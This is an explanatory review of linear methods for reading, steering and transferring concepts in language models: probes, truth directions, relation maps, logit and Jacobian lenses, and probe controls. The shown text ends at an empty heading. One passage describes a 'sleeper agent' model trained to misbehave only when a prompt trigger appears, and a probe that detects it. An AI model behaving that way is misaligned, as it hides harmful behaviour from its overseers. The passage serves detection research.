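# Linear access to concepts in language models: reading, steering, transfer between models, and testing whether information was removed

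## What it means for a concept to be linearly accessible

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Internally, it works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. A concept is linearly accessible when very simple arithmetic on these vectors can detect or change it, and many human concepts are accessible in this way. For example, a weighted sum of the numbers is often enough to tell whether a passage is in French or Spanish, whether a film review is favourable, or roughly where a city is. Adding a fixed vector can often shift the output from one language or mood to another.

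### Hidden states and three operations

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector it receives. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write this as x → x + r(x) for image networks of the same design. In a language model, the correction for one token also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector at "Curie" can reflect the "Marie" before it. The hidden state, written h, is a token's vector after a given layer, the sum of its starting vector and all the corrections so far. It typically has a few thousand entries, and researchers also call it the residual stream.

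Nearly everything that follows uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then u·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Since u has length one, this number is how far h extends along u. Adding a vector at right angles to u, even one as large as (8, −6), to h leaves the dot product at 2. A direction is a unit vector like u that researchers take to represent a concept.

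Three operations use this machinery:

- **Reading** computes a score, w·h + b. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting on labelled examples, and the fitted pair is a linear probe. A high score predicts that the concept is present.
- **Steering** replaces h with h + a·v while the model runs. The vector v stands for the concept and the number a sets the dose.
- **Transfer** computes M·h + c, where h comes from one model and the result should approximate the hidden state of another model on the same text. M is a matrix, so each entry of the prediction is its own weighted sum.

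The usual score for a two-way probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose the positives score 3 and 1 and the negatives score 2 and 0. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the constant b doesn't affect it. It is often more useful to compare a probe with a baseline, the score a probe reaches when the information sought is absent, than with chance. For example, a probe for birthplaces can score well above chance just because names correlate with countries.

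### Four claims, and what would refute each

People say that a concept "is linear" and may mean any of four things.

Readability is the claim that some w and b predict the concept from h to within a stated error. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this claim is definitely true or false only once the model, layer, concept and collection of texts are fixed. The claim then fails if the best linear probe does no better on fresh examples than the baseline. If a trained probe fails this test, the main other explanation is too little training data. Alain and Bengio note that fitting such a probe with the standard loss is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

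Steerability is the claim that adding a·v changes the output as a change in the concept would, and changes nothing else. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives an example. In LLaMA-2 7B, the most likely next word after "Long live the" is "king". Adding more and more of a male-to-female vector makes "queen" the most likely and moves "king" out of the top five. It would count against steerability if the output did not change, if a random vector of the same length changed it just as much, or if predictions on unrelated text became much worse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes vectors that have the intended effect on average but no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts.

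A concept can be readable from a hidden state h without being steerable. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, since a probe can show that h contains a concept, but later layers may not use it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models, where a classifier may separate the classes even though no consistent direction leads from one class to another. Even when a concept is both readable and steerable, the vector that reads it can differ from the vector that steers it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with the concepts "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on their example, suppose each unit of "cat" adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and each unit of "happy" adds (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) then reads "cat" perfectly, since its dot product with (1, 1)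 is zero, and (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly. But adding the "cat" probe to h as a steering vector raises the "cat" reading by 2 and lowers the "happy" reading by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead changes only the "cat" reading.

Transfer is the claim that one M and one c, fitted on some texts, predict the second model's hidden states on other texts well enough that a probe for the concept still works on the predicted states. If a probe that worked in the second model drops to baseline on the predicted states, the claim is false for that concept. A good match on the texts used for fitting is almost no evidence of transfer. If the hidden states have 4,000 entries and the researcher fits M on 1,000 texts, an exact match is normally possible whatever the two models have in common, because there are more free weights than constraints. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a related point in *The Linear Representation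 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that on samples this small, a similarity measure unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between models.

The other claims are that some vector or matrix exists, while linear removal is the claim that no linear probe predicts the concept better than a constant guess. One probe that succeeds on fresh texts therefore refutes it, but a few failed probes only make it more plausible. Even after linear removal, a non-linear probe might still recover the concept, or a little fine-tuning might bring it back, so a developer who says that a model has "forgotten" something is usually claiming much more than linear removal.

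### Kinds of fact

The word "fact" covers several targets in this literature. Some studies run a sentence such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" through the model and try to read off whether the statement is true. Others take the hidden state for Curie's name and try to identify her birthplace, Warsaw, from among many cities. A study of quantities would take the hidden state for "Warsaw" and try to read off the city's latitude, about 52 degrees north. A study of membership would test whether a given text about Curie was in the model's training data.

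These concepts differ in what a probe must read from h. Truth is a single yes-or-no property, and one direction could in principle serve for statements on every subject. A birthplace needs a separate score for each city. Latitude is a number, so the probe is a regression. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted weighted sums to the coordinates of places, using the hidden state at the last token of each name in Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Membership depends on a particular model's training history, so the same paragraph can be a positive example for one model and a negative example for another. Lee and colleagues tabulate linear findings for board positions, sentiment, coordinates, truthfulness and much else, but none for membership.

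Linear methods can work well for one target and poorly for a similar one. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% with no change to the model. The survey also covers work in which a linear map takes countries to their capitals but fails to take companies to their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. Later work found that such maps tend to appear when the two names often occur together in the training data.

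If a truth probe works, it is weak evidence that birthplaces are linearly readable and almost no evidence that a document's membership in the training data is. After unlearning, a model might retain every fact in a deleted document because other documents contain the same facts, and a failed membership probe would not reveal this.

### Information for whom?

A model's layers compute everything from the input text, so they cannot contain more information about the text's language or topic than the text itself does. Why, then, can a probe find a concept only after several layers?

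Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, answer by counting information relative to a reader. Shannon's classical measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an intercepted encrypted message reveals the enemy's plans about as well as the plain text would. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set V of permitted predictors. Let H(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise (the negative log of the probability given to the right answer) that any predictor in V achieves on Y when it sees X, and let H(Y) be the lowest it achieves when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

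I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information. If Y is a number and V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, it equals the variance of Y times R², the share of that variance a linear regression explains.

The amount of usable information depends on V. In a small example, a hidden state has two entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether they agree. A linear reader gets no usable information, because the label is uncorrelated with either entry or any weighted sum of them. A reader that can multiply the entries gets the full bit. If the next layer computes the product and writes it into a third entry, the linear reader also gets the full bit, even though the Shannon information about the label hasn't increased. Computation can therefore create usable information, as decryption does. *Bridging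 Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold a lot of information about a label but very little that a restricted reader can use.

Calling a concept "linearly readable" is a claim about a class of readers as much as about the model. Alain and Bengio give the example of a lion. A hex dump of an image file contains more information than the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to escape. They then measured the effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by fitting a separate probe at each layer. The probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they list. Some of that drop may come from the probes having more inputs at deeper layers. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over the whole image, which left 3 numbers for the probe at the input and 2,048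 for the one at the end. But the error also fell among layers with the same number of channels, from 0.77 to 0.51 over one stretch of six, so the extra width can't explain the whole drop.

Garg and colleagues work out how much larger a hidden state must be if its features are to be read by weighted sums alone. Suppose the hidden state h is a sum of feature vectors, one for each of m possible features, with at most k features active in any one text. A suitable non-linear reader can recover all the features if h has on the order of k·log(m/k) entries, while a linear reader needs close to k² times a logarithm. Ten times as many simultaneous features would then require roughly ten times the width for the non-linear reader and roughly a hundred times for the linear one. In both cases the hidden state can store far more features than it has entries. But a model could build its hidden states purely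 by adding feature vectors and still contain some features that no linear probe can recover.

### The linear representation hypothesis and its variants

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the vectors a network had learned for single words and found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is very close to "queen". The same arithmetic correctly answered almost 40% of their questions about grammatical analogies, which was impressive at the time. Such results depended heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues cite a later set of word vectors, GloVe, that scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

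Layer probes followed in 2016, and in 2022 an influential paper on toy networks popularised the general claim that neural networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, and 447 in 2025. The hypothesis has a strong form, that all features are linear directions, and a weak form, that some are. The strong form looks false, since models appear to place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, because its defenders can exclude any feature that turns out not to be linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, layer, feature and dataset.

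Park and colleagues gave the hypothesis its best-known formal version. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as king/queen and man/woman, and call the concept linear if the differences between the paired output vectors all point in the same direction. A model's log-odds for "queen" over "king" equal the dot product of the final hidden state with the difference between the two words' output vectors. If that difference is a multiple of a shared concept vector, the concept vector works as a probe. A second theorem covers steering, and with a suitable choice of geometry (their "causal inner product") one vector can be used for both probing and steering. Of 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 7B, 26 showed the expected alignment. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

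These theorems apply only to the final layer, and by "concept" they mean a property of the next word. The same limit applies to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which derives from next-word prediction, under assumptions about how concepts generate text, that the final representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts. Most experiments, however, find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

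The newest criticism, from Yao and colleagues in September 2026, is that what has been treated as one hypothesis is several, depending on which changes to the hidden states count as leaving the representation the same. Suppose two models have hidden states that differ only by an invertible linear map, h′ = Ah. If they count as having the same representation for every such A, then angles and lengths are not properties of the representation, because A can change both. If only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve the representation, angles become meaningful. If only rotations do, lengths become meaningful too, and so does the dose of a steering vector. Probes and steering vectors also change by different rules, v′ = Av for steering and w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw for probes. If A doubles the first coordinate, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). They now point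 in different directions, though each does the same job as before.

Yao and colleagues accept that angles and lengths are facts about a trained model, since the model comes with one particular set of coordinates. But they think these facts should be treated as specific to that training run until someone shows that they hold across several.

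## Reading a fact with a linear probe

To build a linear probe, a researcher writes examples that differ in the concept, picks a token and a layer, records the hidden states there, fits the weights, and tests them on examples left out of the fit. The fitting is routine, and choosing the examples and designing the test take most of the judgement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) followed these steps to find out whether Llama-2 models represent true and false statements differently, and had experimental reasons for most of their choices.

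### Writing the examples

The two groups of examples should differ in the concept and as little else as possible. Marks and Tegmark's simplest set uses one template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that true and false sentences share their grammar and topic. They also kept to simple, uncontroversial claims. If a probe fails on a hard question, the model may not have learned the answer, in which case the failure is weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

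Within a single template, a property other than truth can correlate with truth. In the city sentences, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, so a probe that detected only plausible wording would do well. In the negated sentences, the correlation was −0.63. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is still the most probable country after "not in". A probe trained on both kinds of sentence therefore gains little accuracy from tracking plausibility. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on some of the true/false sets and worse than chance on others, especially where true sentences were improbable, so plausibility alone cannot explain the truth probes' performance.

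The examples used to build a probe don't have to mention the behaviour it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. To detect this, those researchers took the average hidden state after the answer "yes" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average after "no". The resulting direction distinguished triggered prompts from others with an AUROC above 0.99. However, the two kinds of prompt produced hidden states so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them, which makes the score less impressive.

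### Choosing the token and the layer

A ten-token sentence produces 400 hidden states in a 40-layer model. Marks and Tegmark narrowed these down by patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. One prompt contained the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The other replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", and both ended with "This statement is:". They saved the hidden states from the Toronto prompt, then ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time overwriting one hidden state with its Toronto counterpart and measuring how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

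In LLaMA-2-13B, the states that mattered were in three places. The states over the city's name probably just identify the city. The states at the end of the prompt already contain the answer, since the model's output matrix turns them directly into words like "true". Marks and Tegmark probed the states in between, over the statement's last word and full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement but not yet the request to judge whether it is true.

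The full stop was the better of those two positions. At the last word, the main differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself, so sentences ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* similarly reports that a probe recovered the dates of newspaper headlines noticeably better from an added full stop than from the last word. For a fact about a person or place, probes usually read the last token of the name, because the model processes text from left to right and the hidden states at earlier tokens reflect only part of the name. Adding ten random tokens before the name made coordinates and dates harder to read, while adding an explicit question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" made almost no difference.

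A way to choose a layer that takes less work is to fit a probe at every layer and keep the best, provided the final test uses other examples. The middle of the model is a good first guess. For places and dates, accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) probed 11 models for whether an answer is correct. The best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way up in every model with at least a billion parameters, but at the very end in the much smaller GPT-2 models.

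The recorded hidden states form a table with a row for each example and a column for each entry of h. Researchers usually subtract the average row before fitting. If they also rescale the columns, they should compute the scale from the training examples alone, or information about the test examples leaks into the fit.

### Three ways to fit the weights

Let μ₊ be the average hidden state of the training examples with the concept and μ₋ the average of those without it. The simplest weights are the mean difference:

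w = μ₊ − μ₋

With the threshold halfway between the two averages, this probe assigns each example to whichever average is nearer. The Fisher discriminant adds a correction:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states around their own group's average, so the correction turns the weights away from directions in which examples vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. Regularised logistic regression has no closed formula. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it searches for the w and b that minimise

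Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples and the last term penalises large weights.

A numerical example shows how the mean-difference and Fisher probes differ. Suppose a true statement adds (1, 0) to a two-entry hidden state and a false one adds (−1, 0). A second feature, such as the sentence's formality, adds a random multiple of (1, 1) with variance 1, and each entry also has noise of variance 0.1, all normally distributed. The mean difference points along (1, 0), the direction that encodes truth, but its score also picks up formality, and it classifies 83% of statements correctly. Fisher's formula gives weights proportional to (1.1, −1), which nearly cancel formality and raise accuracy to 99%. On a new collection of texts where formality lies along (1, −1), the mean difference still classifies 83% correctly, but the Fisher probe drops to 70%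 because its weights now amplify formality.

Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the correction only when the test statements came from the same collection as the training statements. They also proved that logistic regression finds Fisher's direction, given unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups. With real data, the direction depends heavily on the penalty λ. A heavy penalty keeps the weights close to zero, where every example has about the same influence on them, so with groups of equal size the direction approaches the mean difference. With no penalty, if a plane can separate the groups, the direction converges to that of the separating plane with the widest margin, which depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary. A separating plane almost always exists when there are fewer examples than entries in the hidden state, as with Marks and Tegmark's 354 negated translations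 from Spanish and hidden states of 4,096 entries or more.

The mean difference is the best default when labels are scarce or the probe must work on new subjects, and it has also tended to do better when researchers use the direction for steering. The Fisher discriminant is better when new cases come from the same source as the training examples and there are many more examples than entries in the hidden state. With fewer examples than entries, Σ has no inverse, so the researcher must add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ or first reduce the hidden states to a few dimensions. Logistic regression makes sense when there are many labels and the two groups differ in spread as well as in average, since it doesn't assume a common covariance.

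In practice, the mean difference and logistic regression often read facts with similar accuracy. The mean difference was less accurate than logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7B but about as accurate on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Cho and colleagues found that logistic regression and the nearer-average rule scored within half a percentage point of each other on Qwen2-7B with up to 100 labels. With 400 labels, the nearer-average rule did better, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.894 for logistic regression.

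### Testing on held-out statements

Researchers usually test a probe on a random fifth of the examples, held out from training. This test is too easy if near-copies end up in both the training and test sets, so Cho and colleagues kept all the answers to a question in the same set. Marks and Tegmark tested probes on different datasets from the ones used for training. In the two larger models, probes trained only on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were over 95% accurate on whether a Spanish word had the stated English meaning. The two kinds of sentence have no obvious common feature apart from being true or false.

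Transfer of this kind improved with model size. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" sentences separated in the opposite direction from true and false "smaller than" sentences, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separated in the same direction. A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, where city sentences and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction. A probe fitted on plain city sentences at an early layer would therefore tend to label true negations false.

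Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that training on next-word prediction produces a truth direction because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer model on such data. It memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction error. They found a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

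Even a probe that passes these tests may be reading something correlated with the concept, and ruling that out takes separate controls. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their simple statements.

### Correct answers and popular errors

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues ran each question and answer through models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters and probed the last token. The AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. In four models, they also tried methods that use only the output, such as the probability the model assigns to the answer being true. These scored between 0.44 and 0.64, while the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. But on three ordinary question sets, output-only methods did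 about as well as probes for Qwen2-7B. Probing seems to help most when a model confidently repeats a popular error.

Cho and colleagues projected the hidden states onto a few directions, chosen for how strongly they varied with the label, and found that every model did best with two to eight. Performance fell when they used more. GPT-2's AUROC dropped from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, presumably because the extra directions mostly gave the classifier noise to fit. Within the small subspace, the two groups differed mainly in their averages and not in their shape, which explains why assigning each example to the group with the nearer average works so well. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC achieved with all the data.

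Transfer was much worse than Marks and Tegmark's results suggest. Probes fitted on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on sets of science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, which is close to guessing. On another dataset, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe fitted on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the wrong answers higher. The information was present in both cases, but the directions fitted on the two datasets were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08. Fitting a probe on several datasets at once raised the average score on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped in the GPT-2 models. Those are both the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so the results don't show which of the two differences matters.

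One possible reason for the disagreement is format. Marks and Tegmark used short declarative sentences, while these datasets arrange questions, passages and answers in different ways. In any case, someone who wants a general correctness probe should train it on several formats. The answers in this study were supplied to the model, so the results don't show how well such a probe would work on answers a model writes itself.

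### Places and dates

For its regression probes, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* puts the hidden states in the rows of a matrix A and the coordinates or dates in Y, and computes

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where λ again keeps the weights small. Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets, three of places and three of dates: the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of headlines. They also fitted a non-linear probe with 256 hidden units, to see whether the weighted sum was missing anything. The results below are for Llama-2-70B, with R² measured on unseen names. The error is the share of other names whose predictions land closer to the right answer than the name's own prediction does, so guessing gives 0.5.

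| Dataset | Names | R², linear | R², non-linear | Error, random split | Error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
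| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

The non-linear probe was worse than the linear one in three of the six cases and at most slightly better in the other three, which is good evidence that a weighted sum captures most of the available information.

The last column helps check whether the geography is in the model or only in the probe. A model might store only which country a place is in, as a separate direction for each country. A probe could then score well by giving each of these directions a weight equal to the country's latitude, but it would have no weight for a country missing from its training data. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries, the error more than doubled but stayed far from 0.5, and the probe placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, though not at the right coordinates. They call this weak evidence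 that the model itself represents space, since it might also store regions that cross national borders. For dates, leaving out a whole century, decade or year made little difference.

### Relations between two things

An instrument or a birthplace is one of many possible words. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to find a single linear map for each relation that would take any subject to its answer. Let s be the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". Many non-linear layers lie between the two. The approximation is

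o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W is the derivative of o with respect to s (its Jacobian), which describes how each entry of o responds to a small change in each entry of s. The researchers computed this matrix for eight subjects and averaged the results, then averaged the remainder, o − Ws, to get b. The factor β is greater than one because the derivative tends to give too small a change in o. An ordinary linear regression fitted on eight subjects did worse, as one would expect, because eight pairs of vectors are too few to determine W, whereas the derivative for each subject is already a complete matrix.

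They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often the map's top word matched the model's own. For almost half of the relations, the two matched more than 60% of the time. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried matched more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named 69 of them. The relations with the lowest match rates were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. One explanation they offer is that these relations have too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly.

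Where a map exists, it can reveal facts that are missing from the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues gave the model 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, for example stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, while applying the map to the last mention of the subject, such as "England", ranked it first 54% of the time.

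The uneven pattern persists in newer models. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo-3-7B and found a match rate of 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers.

### Readouts that need no labels

A model already contains one linear reader, the output matrix W_U, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed applying it to earlier layers. This is the logit lens:

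logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The method needs no labels or fitting, but it assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer does. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier work found the method's readings unreliable in early layers, biased towards certain tokens, and useless on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. One remedy, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to match the model's final output. This map can use anything in the hidden state that correlates with the output, even if the later layers don't use it.

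The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, carries the hidden state forward first. For layer ℓ, it uses the average derivative

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

taken over many ordinary texts, over positions t, and over the same or later positions t′. The readout is then

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

If J is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Suppose instead that the later layers add three times the first entry of h to the second, and that the output matrix uses the second entry as the score for "trumpet". Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives the state (1, 0) a "trumpet" score of 0. The matrix J turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), so the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 3. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that each token's score is the dot product of h with a fixed vector, apart from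 a scaling factor common to all tokens. The lens is therefore equivalent to one linear probe per token, with weights that come from the model rather than from labelled examples.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives the original recipe for fitting J, which uses 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens and skips the first 16 positions of each. The fitted J applies to every task, but *U-Space* (2026) notes that it applies to only one checkpoint of one model.

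Gurnee and colleagues' main evidence is causal. According to *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the lens to audit unlearned models, the lens revealed concepts in intermediate layers before they appeared in the output. It also reports that steering along the lens's directions, ablating them and swapping representations confirmed that the model used what the lens read. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that Gurnee and colleagues located these concepts between 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. The looped-transformer study ran similar interventions on models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and these also changed the models' words and answers as predicted.

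The lens has limits that a fitted probe doesn't. It reads single tokens, so concepts without their own word are hard to find, and it's hard to tell from a first token such as "University" which university the model is representing. The lens also uses the same average derivative for every prompt, although the true derivative depends on the prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts hidden states into eight clusters and averages the derivative within each.

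Rohweder and colleagues used the same idea to ask why relation maps work for capitals but not for fathers. They computed derivatives with the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", which mentions no relation, and checked how highly the resulting lens ranked the answer the model would give for each relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the match rate of the relation's own map. A linear map seems to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state before the model is asked about the relation. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father only 11% of the time. Some relations have high match rates because their answers are easy to guess. A map from first names to genders has only two possible answers, and the model's answer about where a person studied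 began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. The match rates are also somewhat inflated, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each map on the same subjects they scored.

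## Checking that the probe reads the concept and not something else

Choosing a layer on the same examples used to score the probe causes mild overfitting, but fitting the weights can cause much worse overfitting. A probe with 4,096 weights and 1,000 training examples has more free weights than constraints, like a transfer map fitted on too few texts. If the hidden states are in general position (roughly, none is an exact weighted sum of the others), the probe can classify all its training examples correctly even when the labels are assigned at random. Its training accuracy is therefore no evidence that it reads the concept.

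A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how many examples it takes before a linear probe can no longer fit most arbitrary labellings. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the share of all two-way labellings that a plane can separate equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 4,096 dimensions, the share is 100% up to 4,097 examples, still nearly 100% at 7,800, exactly half at 8,194 and almost zero at 8,600. Truth probes tend to be fitted on far fewer examples than that. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used 700 to 1,400 statements per task to fit probes on Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions.

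The coin-toss probe is right about half the time on fresh examples, so only held-out scores count. Choosing the layer on the test examples may bias held-out scores only slightly. When Cho and colleagues instead chose the layer and the number of directions on separate splits of the data, the AUROC changed by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 for GPT-2-Large.

A probe can score well on held-out data by reading something other than the concept. Most controls remove the concept, or what the model has learned about it, and measure how much of the score remains.

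### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and test it again. The score should be at chance. If the AUROC is consistently 0.6, the procedure is faulty, perhaps because the researcher used the test labels to choose among many layers. For probes scored by accuracy, the control also reveals imbalanced classes, since a probe can reach 90% after training on shuffled labels if 90% of the examples are positive. A single shuffle can score well by chance, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographic knowledge, averaged the results of ten.

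Passing this control rules out little, because shuffling destroys every pattern in the labels, including any unwanted one the probe relied on. A better control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from earlier positions, so a probe could have scored well by reading position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

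Another possible error is that the probe memorises labels for individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. In their control task, every distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Run" might always count as a preposition, for example. Since the same words recur in the test sentences, a probe can do well by recognising each word and remembering its tag, but not by knowing any grammar. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

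| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task. But the large non-linear probe could have got most of its score by memorising words, and even the linear probe memorised a lot. A probe of facts can also score well by memorising if the test set contains near-copies of training examples.

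Selectivity can be hard to interpret, because a high score on the control task may mean only that words are easy to recognise at that layer. The task is meant to use tags that the hidden states contain no information about, but the hidden states do identify the word, and the word determines its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang found a similar ambiguity when comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

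### An untrained model and the words alone

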